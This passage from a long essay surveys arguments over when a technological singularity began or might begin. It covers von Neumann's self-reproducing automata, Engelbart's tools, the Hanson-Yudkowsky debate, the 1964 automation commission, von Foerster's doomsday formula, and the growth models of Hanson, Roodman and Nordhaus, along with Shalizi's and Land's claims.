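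Living things plainly escape this. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann hoped that knowledge of organisms would help people think about artificial automata, and vice versa. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he called self-replication trivial in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, since crystals replicate without growing more complex. He was more interested in finding the least complexity at which evolution by natural selection becomes possible.

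Von Neumann's solution borrowed from the mathematician Alan Turing, who had described a universal computing machine that could carry out any computation, given a coded description of it. Von Neumann imagined a universal construction machine with three parts.

1. A *constructor* reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine.
2. A *copier* duplicates a description without reading its meaning.
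3. A *controller* runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied description inside the new machine.

If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the offspring can do everything its parent could. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to duplicate, much as the Lisp compiler was both the program that ran and the text it translated. Because the copier duplicates it, the description does not have to include a description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on forever.

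If the description also includes a fourth device, such as a loom, each offspring comes with a loom. If an accident changes the loom's part of the description, the offspring has a different loom and passes it on, while the machinery of reproduction still works. *From Idea to Reality* explains that such machines could therefore evolve to perform more complex tasks besides reproducing. Marshall had imagined something like this in "Ye Machine" eighty years earlier, but hadn't worked out how the copying would work.

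Machines can build only things simpler than themselves until they are complex enough to contain both a constructor and a copier. They can then build their equals, and something more complex when the descriptions change. Von Neumann wrote in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, that the process could become "explosive" above a critical size.

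The word makes the argument sound closer to an intelligence explosion than it is. Von Neumann showed that complexity can increase from one generation to the next, but nothing in his design makes each generation arrive sooner than the last. He also did not explain where better descriptions would come from, apart from lucky accidents. A universal constructor will build a superior machine if someone gives it the plans, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine draws up the plans itself.

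No computer of the 1960s was above von Neumann's threshold on its own, because computers output symbols, while people in factories built the next computer. Counted as one system, the computers, factories and engineers did produce successors more complex than the system itself, but toolmakers with hammers and files had been doing the same for centuries, and people could reproduce long before there were any machines. The threshold can therefore date a transition only if machines cross it without people.

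### Engelbart's plan to improve the improvers

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to keep people involved and make them more capable. His 1962 report, "Augmenting Human Intellect", set out to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Nielsen (2015) quotes a passage in which Engelbart explains that he meant "a way of life in an integrated domain" rather than isolated tricks. In that domain, hunches and trial and error would exist alongside good notation, sophisticated methods and electronic aids.

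Engelbart planned for his group to build tools that would help it build better tools. A programmer with a better text editor can write the next editor sooner, and a team that can find its old notes on a screen wastes less time repeating itself. The machines he was planning for hardly existed yet. Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, points out that 1962 was also the year Ivan Sutherland wrote Sketchpad, the program that introduced computer-aided design.

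In 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated the computer mouse in public for the first time, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The group also showed linked documents and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

### Why the group did not pull ahead

Engelbart's group had a plan for recursive self-improvement, a skilled staff and several years. If self-improving tools can set off runaway improvement, the group's work should have shown some sign of it. Robin Hanson raised this point in a series of blog posts in November 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange.

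Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. These relations can form a circle, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, the tools may improve together very quickly for a while. These bursts usually end, and Hanson counts at most three in history that lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

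Hanson then imagines a company, UberTool, that finds a promising set of tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to come out only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of, though Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. Yet his tools do not seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving its tools.

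Hanson thinks a few more brilliant ideas would not have helped Engelbart, and doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users rather than within a single team. In a later post, he adds that competitors copy the best among them when information leaks, and that when firms buy from one another, a firm's suppliers share in its success. Both effects keep the leader from getting far ahead. Hanson then asks why a small group of AI minds, or a single one, should manage what UberTool could not.

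Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead but gives a different reason in his reply, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He compares Engelbart's tools to a compiler that makes programs run faster. If the compiler is run on its own source code, it may become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed does not make it any better at finding further improvements. Hart and Levin's compiler would have reached the same limit on its second run.

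In a comment on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson had asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with 1950 tools, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answers that the size of the first gain hardly matters compared with how much further gain it produces.

He thinks it would have produced little, because most of the work of invention happens inside the head. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into using the typewriter. The true gain would be 2%, because the writer still has to come up with the sentences, and a mouse doesn't make that easier.

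Yudkowsky also calculates how much a whole team gains from its tools. If they make the team 50% more productive, and this leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%, the team ends up about two-thirds more productive before the process dies out. The outside world may have a thousand times as many brains as the team. If the team also creates only 1% of the progress it uses, because it buys its chips and electricity like everyone else, a 50% improvement in its own work raises its overall rate of progress by only 0.5%. He compares this to a lump of uranium in which each split atom causes, on average, fewer than one more to split, so the reaction fades.

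Hanson and Yudkowsky explain different parts of what happened. Hanson explains how the mouse came into general use while Engelbart gained no lasting advantage, since his ideas spread to people who could add the thousands of small improvements. Yudkowsky explains why the gains did not compound even inside the laboratory, where leaks made no difference.

The two explanations also lead to opposite expectations about AI. If Engelbart failed because useful knowledge is scattered, a laboratory run by machines would have the same problem, but if he failed because no tool could speed up human thought, a tool that thinks would remove the obstacle. Engelbart's history doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that he would fail. It is also fairly weak evidence, since his money ran out and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gives a measurement of how productive his team was. Yudkowsky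 admits to inferring a lot from a single paper, and his factor of ten is only a supposition.

Someone who believes the Singularity is already underway could say that both men should have looked at the whole computer industry rather than one laboratory. Engelbart's laboratory did not produce runaway improvement, but the industry did roughly what he had planned, with each generation of machines helping to design the next. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He writes that some of the ways people use computers to improve computers are close to repeatable cycles, and that the mouse did spread around the world, though through a "broad slow cascade" that merged into ordinary economic growth.

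In a comment he goes further and says that, relative to the rest of the biosphere, humanity is already in a "FOOM", his word for a burst of very rapid self-improvement. He says it doesn't seem fast to people because they are inside it, and he would rather keep the word for things that are very fast relative to the speaker.

That seems the right choice if the word is to have a useful meaning. Compared with biological evolution, a runaway was already underway when people lived in caves, so the arrival of the computer doesn't change the answer. If the standard is instead that of people working in the industry, thousands and later millions of engineers still did the design work in the loop and set its pace.

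### The new era of 1964

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum declaring that "a new era of production has begun". W. H. Ferry, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared it, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*. The thirty-five signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a car worker from Detroit. The economist Gunnar Myrdal signed but noted that he did not completely agree.

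The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine. The committee expected cybernation to provide almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and thought its principles were as different from industry's as industry's had been from farming's. Since most people could buy goods only because they had jobs, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

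In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) called automation "something completely new" and said that the latest machines were "being built practically to repair themselves". Thornton had made nearly the same remark in 1847, but as a joke about the future.

The committee offered numbers as well.

- Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, above both the historical and the postwar average. The committee dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960 and expected the rate to climb further.
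- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s. Counting people who had given up looking, the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure.
- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 by its own efforts. The committee suggested that it might create no significant number in the years ahead.

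It attributed this to machines gaining abilities faster than many people could. It cited the Secretary of Labor, who had said that the average new machine had skills equivalent to a high school diploma.

The memorandum's claims were mainly about growth and upheaval, with some about capability. The committee did not argue that machines were designing better machines. But unlike many later announcements of a new era, the memorandum gave a starting date, a rate and a forecast for growth, so its growth claim could be proved wrong.

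### What the commission found

A White House aide answered on 6 April that the President had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August, and its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, came out in February 1966.

The New York Review of Books wrote that the government had appointed the commission to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. One of the other twelve, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. But the union leader Walter Reuther was also a member, and he had little reason to play down the threat to jobs.

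The commission treated output per man-hour, the goods and services produced in an hour of work, as the best available sign of technological change. It warned that education, health and equipment also affect the figure, but reasoned that any great change in technology would probably show up in it.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per man-hour, whole private economy | 2% a year (35 years before the end of the Second World War) | 3.2% a year (1947–65) |
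| The same, without farming | 2% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Average time from discovery to commercial product, in a sample of 20 innovations | 37 years (1885–1919) | 14 years (1945–64) |
| Unemployment | 5.1% (when Congress passed the law) | 4.0% (when the commission finished) |

The commission concluded that the pace of change had increased and might increase further, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". It also did not expect one in the next ten years. Output per hour doubles in about 36 years at 2% annual growth and in about 24 years at 3%, which the commission thought was enough to explain why people felt everything was changing.

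These figures weaken several of the memorandum's claims. The rate of over 3.5% that the committee took for an upsurge is only slightly above the postwar trend of 3.2%. Over three years, the difference adds up to about 1% of output per hour. An ordinary recovery from a recession could easily produce that, and the American economy was recovering from one in 1961.

Productivity growth did accelerate after the war, but more than half of the acceleration disappears when farming is left out. Farm productivity rose 5.7% a year, and the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The commission's chairman blamed mechanical cotton pickers, combine harvesters and chemicals for driving workers to the cities, none of which needed a computer. The prewar average is also a low base for comparison because it includes the Depression.

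The commission reasoned that unemployment falls only when total output grows faster than the combined growth of output per hour and the labour force, minus any decline in working hours. For the years ahead, it expected output per hour in the whole economy to grow 2.8% a year, the labour force to grow 1.9%, and hours to shrink by perhaps 0.3%. Output would therefore have to grow about 4.4% a year just to keep unemployment level. If it grew more slowly, people would lose work even without unusual advances in machines. The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand for goods. Recent experience supported this explanation, since demand rose and unemployment fell after a tax cut in 1964.

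The committee could reply that growth would not help people whose skills were obsolete. Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum, argued in "Automation and the State", an article in *Commentary*, that output had been growing by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. But in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The least educated gained the most from higher demand, although they should have been the last to benefit if machines had already shut them out of work.

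War spending complicates this evidence. According to the memorandum, military and space budgets were already hiding much of the problem, and by early 1966 the war in Vietnam was adding to demand. The commission acknowledged this and warned against complacency. Still, the committee's explanation implied that extra demand could not reach unskilled workers, and it did reach them, regardless of where the money came from.

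The commission also published government projections that employment would rise from 70.4 million to 88.7 million by 1975 if unemployment could be kept to 3%. Actual employment that year, during a deep recession, was about 86 million. This was below the projection, but the economy had still added more than 15 million jobs.

The commission's evidence was much weaker against a slower version of the claim, that computers would eventually transform the economy. Edwin Mansfield, an industrial economist whose work the commission used, studied twelve innovations and found an average of about 14 years between invention and first use, and up to another 15 before half the firms in an industry had adopted one. American firms had been buying computers only since the early 1950s. Many of the automatic controls then spreading through steel mills and chemical works were not digital. According to the Computer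 History Museum, they ran at first on analog computers and electromechanical devices, and digital machines took over most of this work only by the 1970s. Productivity figures that stop in 1965 could show that computers had not yet transformed the economy, but could hardly rule out a later transformation.

They were also poorly suited to detecting feedback. Computer design employed such a small share of the American workforce that even if each new machine had halved the time needed to design the next, the average for all farms, shops and factories would barely have changed for years. The evidence against a runaway in the 1960s is that people were involved at every step of the design work, which the commission did not examine.

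The commission's members interpreted its figures differently. Reuther and four others accepted the analysis but complained that the report lacked urgency, since productivity growth had risen by more than half. Philip Sporn, joined by Patrick Haggerty, thought the report gave technology too little credit, and called automation a logical extension of a 200-year history. The commission as a whole said it was "beyond our knowledge" whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more revolutionary than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology. Although it rejected the claim that automation had begun a new era, it too recommended a guaranteed minimum income.

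## 1960 to 2021, looking for the transition in growth records

The commission judged automation by a few decades of American figures. From 1960 on, other researchers looked for a transition in estimates of world population and output that go back thousands of years. These estimates are relevant only to the growth test, but they cover both starting dates considered so far, the 1830s and the 1950s.

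### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a formula for world population that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food and level off. The three thought people might be different because they can talk to each other and cooperate. More people could then mean better protection against hunger and other dangers, so the growth rate would rise with the population:

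growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, while a and k are constants. If k is very large, growth is close to exponential, and if k is 1, it is hyperbolic.

The group fitted this rule to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that k was 0.99. The solution is:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7%. The exact day was a joke, because the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

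The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026, raised to the power 0.99. In 1960, 66.87 years were left, which gives a population of 2.8 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about 3 billion. In 2020, 6.87 years were left, which gives about 27 billion, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions, approximate) |
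|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The real population was ahead of the doomsday curve for about thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, whereas IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell behind from about 1993. The real and predicted populations were nearly equal in those years, so the date of the crossover depends on whose population figures one uses.

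The population growth rate peaked much earlier, in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved, according to Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, but 2.1% by 1980 and 14% by 2020. Growth had therefore stopped accelerating a quarter of a century before the total fell below the curve, and anyone who watched only the total during that time would have thought the old trend was intact.

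Von Foerster's predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed without incident, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Life.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему «конец света» 13 ноября 2026 года не наступил* (2026) reports that researchers in Vienna held a conference on failed forecasts that day, and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) calls the model exponential, but an exponential model would never have produced a date, because exponential growth doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

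Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect famine, since people had always found the technology to feed themselves, and joked that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate is now slightly less than half, so the formula failed partly because people did what the paper recommended, though probably few did so because of the paper.

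The formula also fails when run backwards, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Although it fit two thousand years closely, it was a poor guide to both the distant past and the near future.

### Hanson's growth modes

A long acceleration could be one smooth curve or several stretches of steady growth, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output the second way, with one exponential each for foraging, farming and industry.

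| Mode | Approximate doubling time of the world economy | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times faster |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times faster |

Hanson describes both jumps as roughly a hundredfold. On these figures, the move to farming was the larger jump, although it took much longer. Anyone who calls industry a singularity because it brought a lasting increase in the growth rate must also call farming one. Hanson accepts this, and his 2008 article "Economics of the Singularity" treats both as earlier examples of the kind of event that intelligent machines might cause next.

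A new mode of growth can exist for more than a century before it shows up in total output. Suppose, as a made-up example, that farming produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while industry produces 1 unit and doubles every 15. After 75 years industry produces 32 units, about 3% of the total, and an economist looking at world output would see almost nothing unusual. After 150 years it produces 1,024 and has nearly caught up with farming. After 300 years it produces over a million, and farming is a tiny share of the total.

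This makes "when did it start?" harder to answer than the table suggests. Hanson's fit also has farming and industry complementing each other rather than simply adding together, which makes the industrial revolution smoother than in the example. When he simply adds the modes together, he needs four instead of three, so even the number of past transitions depends on how the modes combine.

Hanson found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. That takes about eight doublings, or some 120 years at 15 years each, so a successor to industry might be due fairly soon. He said his results "weakly" suggested a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. Two years earlier, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The forecast rests on only two earlier transitions, so it is unsurprising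 that it shifted this much, and it is not much of a guide.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says that nobody disputes that growth has been very fast for the past two hundred years or so. This growth could come from continuous acceleration or from a new mode, and he takes Hanson's paper to be the main attempt to explore the second possibility. The explanation affects how the transition is dated, because a new mode has a beginning, even if it is hard to see, while on a continuous hyperbola the industrial revolution is only a later stretch of an acceleration already happening among the first farmers.

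### Whether the acceleration ended around 1960

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI and forecasting, argued in his 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" that the acceleration was real but is over.

Alexander explains the acceleration by a loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. With each cycle, the population grows and the next idea comes sooner. From about 1960, people who grew richer began to have fewer children, so wealth kept growing but no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. He thought AI might restore the loop, since money could buy machine researchers. Later work on automated research has modeled this possibility in detail.

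The trend in world output also changes at about that time. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) plots the reciprocal of world output (1 divided by output). If output grows hyperbolically, its reciprocal falls in a straight line and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. The points follow such a line from the year 1000 to about 1955, then bend upward, which means growth has slowed relative to the hyperbola. Since then growth has been approximately exponential.

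The same work concludes that the industrial revolution had no effect on the path of growth. That is a much bolder claim, and this type of chart is poorly suited to supporting it, because the effect of an industrial revolution could easily be too small to see. An early economy producing 100 units has a reciprocal of 0.01, while a later one producing 2,000 has a reciprocal of 0.0005. If the later economy suddenly doubled, its point would move down by only 0.00025, a fortieth of the height of the early one.

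Alexander's loop fits population better than output. Total output also depends on how much each person produces, and Roodman notes that its growth has slowed less than population growth. He attributes part of this to poorer countries such as China catching up, which can't go on indefinitely.

### Roodman's model

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion, on the assumption that 4 million people each lived on $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

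He built in randomness because history contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In his model, output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but chance can speed it up or hold it back, and the effects carry forward. He ran the model 10,000 times from the start of the series, and the real record mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results. Among the twenty simulated histories he plotted, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

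When Roodman starts from 2019 instead, his median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. The probability that output never explodes is so small that he compares it to the number of atoms in the universe. The median is still 2047 in Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion avoidable, but the economics still made one inevitable. In a simplified version of his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skill and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, because it creates a second copy of the same economy. Better technology then multiplies the output of both copies. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of output the economy produced. The last row of this table extends Roodman's example by one step, and the right-hand column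 shows the same economy with technology held constant.

| Generation | Amount of each input | Output | Output with frozen technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With frozen technology, output grows exponentially, doubling at each step. When the economy can also invest in technology, output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman points out that this assumption builds steady growth into the model rather than explaining it.

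He still doesn't expect infinite output, because he says real inventions take time to spread, though output could become enormous. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might spike or plunge. The 16-year margin also understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

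Roodman also tested each observation against the history before it, by fitting the model to data up to one date and finding where the next figure fell among its predictions. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. Three such high results in a row would be very unlikely if the model were right, and Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This test is more sensitive than a reciprocal chart, and it is good evidence against the claim that the industrial revolution changed nothing.

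The four figures since 1990, by contrast, are all low. Growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts, and if this pattern continues, the gap should soon become obvious. Roodman's fitted curve puts output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

A participant in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, offers a plausible explanation for these misses. The participant argues that both fast acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, a pattern Roodman left out to keep the mathematics manageable. The participant roughly estimates that including it would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, and suspects, as Alexander does, that population growth drove much of the earlier acceleration and will not do so again.

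### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that should appear before output took off. He asked what would happen if computers and software became steadily more productive while the number of workers stayed the same.

In one simulation, technology made capital 10% more productive every year, and employers could replace workers with machines fairly easily. If capital earns a third of all income, a 10% improvement adds about 3.3% to output. As machines replace workers, capital's share rises, and at 90% the same improvement adds 9%. Economic growth therefore accelerates even though technology keeps improving at the same rate.

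Nordhaus drew six predictions from this, which the same online discussion summarizes along with his findings.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising so slowly that this would take about 100 years |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost was falling only slowly |
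| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly falling |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than 100 years |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not occur before 2100. Hanson, discussing an earlier version of Nordhaus's work in *Failed Singularity Model*, reports that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign.

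The results count against the idea that computers had already set off an economic singularity, since the signs should be stronger during one than before it. The results are weaker evidence about the future, because Nordhaus used only a few decades of data and, in Hanson's account, a fast new mode can grow for years without affecting a national average. The two rows with a timescale of 100 years also depend on present trends continuing at the same pace, which a singularity would change.

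### Why charts of acceleration can mislead

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that the Singularity is "always near". From any point on an exponential curve, the steep part seems to lie just ahead. He expected people to keep waiting for the Singularity after they had AI, and perhaps to realize one day that it had already happened.

This objection doesn't seem to apply to von Foerster's formula, because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a fixed date. If growth were hyperbolic, people who fitted the curve in different centuries should get roughly the same date. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted their date to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

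But the doomsday date stays fixed only while the growth rate keeps rising. In von Foerster's formula, the number of years left is 0.99 divided by the growth rate. When the rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, the formula put doomsday 47 years away, in 2015. By 2020 the rate had halved, which put doomsday 94 years away, in 2114. If growth settles at a constant rate, the formula always puts doomsday the same number of years ahead, as Kelly said. The objection therefore applies fully to growth since about 1960, though not to the longer record before it.

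Kurzweil replied to Kelly that he meant the singularity as an event horizon, like the boundary around a black hole that outsiders cannot see past, rather than a point where a curve becomes infinite. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence produced that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. That threshold does not recede, so his answer about the date is fair. It also means that a steep curve is not evidence that we have reached the threshold.

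Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, raised a different problem with lists of milestones. In his own list, the gaps between great events kept halving, so the events seemed to converge on about 2040. He then suggested that this pattern might come from memory, because people may give about as much attention to the last century as to the thousand years before it, or to the ten thousand before that.

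Suppose a historian records three great events from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, three from between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and three from between 100 and 10 years ago. The average gaps between events are about 3,000, 300 and 30 years, so history appears to accelerate toward the present even if nothing has sped up. A historian who used the same rule in 1500 would have found the same acceleration toward 1500.

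Kurzweil had already addressed a related complaint, that he chose his milestones to suit his argument. His 2005 book combined fifteen lists from other sources, including encyclopedias and a museum, and showed the same acceleration in all of them. That answers the charge of personal bias but not Schmidhuber's objection, because if all fifteen authors remember recent events better, their lists will all have more milestones near the present.

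Estimates of population and output are less exposed to this because they don't depend on anyone judging what is important, but they have a milder version of the same weakness. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine, so any brief spurts of growth among early farmers would not appear in it. The early figures also involve a lot of guesswork. He quotes two historians of population, McEvedy and Jones, who say they did "not often" pull their numbers out of the sky.

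### Looking for a start in the 1830s or the 1950s

The nineteenth century fits the growth test better. Roodman's three high figures show a real break, and growth stayed far above its earlier rate. But they can't date the start to the 1830s, because his series has nothing between 1820 and 1870. Output was also already unusually high in 1820, before Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine. If these records show a beginning at all, it came before the 1830s, and Babbage's engines had no part in it.

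The 1950s are a weaker candidate for the transition because growth slowed when it should have sped up. Growth in world output began to slow relative to the long hyperbolic trend in about 1955, just as companies were buying their first computers, and population growth peaked in the following decade. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes the pace of growth as roughly constant since 1900. On that account, there was no lasting rise that computers could explain.

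Someone who dates the transition to the 1950s could say that computers kept growth from slowing even more, or that they began a new growth mode still too small to see. Nobody can rule out the first with growth records alone, but the second is easier to check with Hanson's kind of arithmetic. If computing had made up a thousandth of the economy in 1955 and its value had doubled every two years, while everything else doubled every 15, it would have overtaken the rest of the economy by about 1978. Yet Nordhaus found that information technology was more than a century away from dominating even the capital stock. A mode that doubled every eight years could still be hidden, since it would need about 170 years to overtake the rest. But it would grow only about twice as fast as industry, whereas farming and industry each sped up growth by a factor of 60 or more.

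## 1994 to 2025, the argument that the Singularity was the industrial revolution

The nineteenth century did better on the growth test than the computer age, and several writers say that it was the Singularity. The version they quote most is *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a blog post of a few hundred words that Shalizi published on 28 November 2010. He introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion" that he had held for years. He wrote that the Singularity was the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", historians' term for the years from the French Revolution to the First World War. He listed six features of a Singularity and marked each one "Check".

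### Shalizi's six checks

Shalizi gives no dates or figures for any of the six, but history offers some for each.

1. *Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably, and even geniuses fail to forecast it.* Henry Adams reckoned that world coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. The Wright brothers flew seven years later.
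2. *Human life changes massively, in its ecology, mentality and social organization.* The 1851 census found about half the people of England and Wales living in towns. Around 1840 a third of grooms and half of brides there signed the marriage register with a mark instead of a name, but by 1913 only about one in a hundred did. That same year a German factory began making ammonia for fertilizer out of nitrogen from the air.
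3. *The old constraints of space and time disappear.* News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. The first lasting telegraph cable cut this to minutes in 1866.
4. *People embrace a fusion with machines.* Ford's moving assembly line of 1913 tied workers to the pace of a conveyor and cut the time to assemble a car chassis from over twelve hours to about an hour and a half.
5. *Vast, inhuman systems process information and control people.* Shalizi means markets and modern bureaucracies, both public and private. For the 1890 American census, clerks punched a card for each of some 63 million people, and electric machines counted the cards.
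6. *These systems keep expanding and drawing in more of the world.* In 1870 European states held about a tenth of Africa. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent.

The second and third checks are the most convincing. The fourth is the weakest, because Ford's workers did not embrace the assembly line. They left so quickly that the company had to hire several times as many men as it employed, and in 1914 it roughly doubled their pay to keep them. Artists such as the Italian Futurist F. T. Marinetti, who looked forward to people merging with their motors, were more enthusiastic. But Kurzweil expects human bodies and minds to merge with machines, which had not happened to either the workers or the Futurists.

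The sixth check has a different problem, because the expansion certainly happened but it is less clear that markets and bureaucracies drove it. Shalizi writes of an "implacable drive" rather than a "purpose" because he thinks these systems have no minds, but the ministers, investors and soldiers who divided up Africa did have purposes.

Most of the six checks repeat what enthusiasts promise for the future, so the post works better as a rebuttal than as a theory of history. If the nineteenth century already had these features, anyone who expects them in the 2040s needs to explain what will be new. Shalizi suggests that science-fiction writers are dreaming about events that have already happened. He borrows Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, to say that people understand an age only when it is nearly over.

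Shalizi gives no reason for ending the Singularity in 1918, and none of the checks involves a slowdown. The economist J. W. Mason, who agrees with Shalizi, tries to supply a reason in *The Singularity Is Over*. He claims that innovation over the past half-century was slower "by any reasonable metric" than in any other fifty-year period since the end of the eighteenth century, but he doesn't name a metric. A reader replied that the industrial revolution was in some sense still happening, since countries such as China were still industrializing.

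### Earlier and later dates

Nick Land, then a philosopher at the University of Warwick, described a much longer Singularity sixteen years before Shalizi, in "Meltdown," an essay he presented at the Virtual Futures conference in spring 1994. In the essay's opening lines, which Quotewise reproduces, a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth when Renaissance rationality and ocean navigation combine with a take-off in trade.

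Epoch Magazine explains Land's idea as a runaway process in which economic and technical systems amplify one another. In a simple version, a market grows large enough to make an expensive machine worth building. The machine makes goods cheaper or carries them farther, which enlarges the market and makes the next machine worth building. Land adds that markets eventually "learn to manufacture intelligence". According to a critical reading in e-flux, he thinks this process may finally discard human beings because they slow it down. For Land, then, the Singularity began in the Renaissance and is still going on.

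Land comes closest to describing the feedback test, but he does not show that history passes it. A loop between markets and machines can continue for centuries without accelerating. If each new machine enlarges the market by 5% and each round takes ten years, the result is ordinary exponential growth. For growth to run away, the rounds would have to get shorter or the gains larger. Spike Art Magazine calls Land's "auto-sophisticating machine runaway" an accurate description of the present AI boom. It cites heavy investment in AI companies, but investment can run out of control even if no machine is improving itself.

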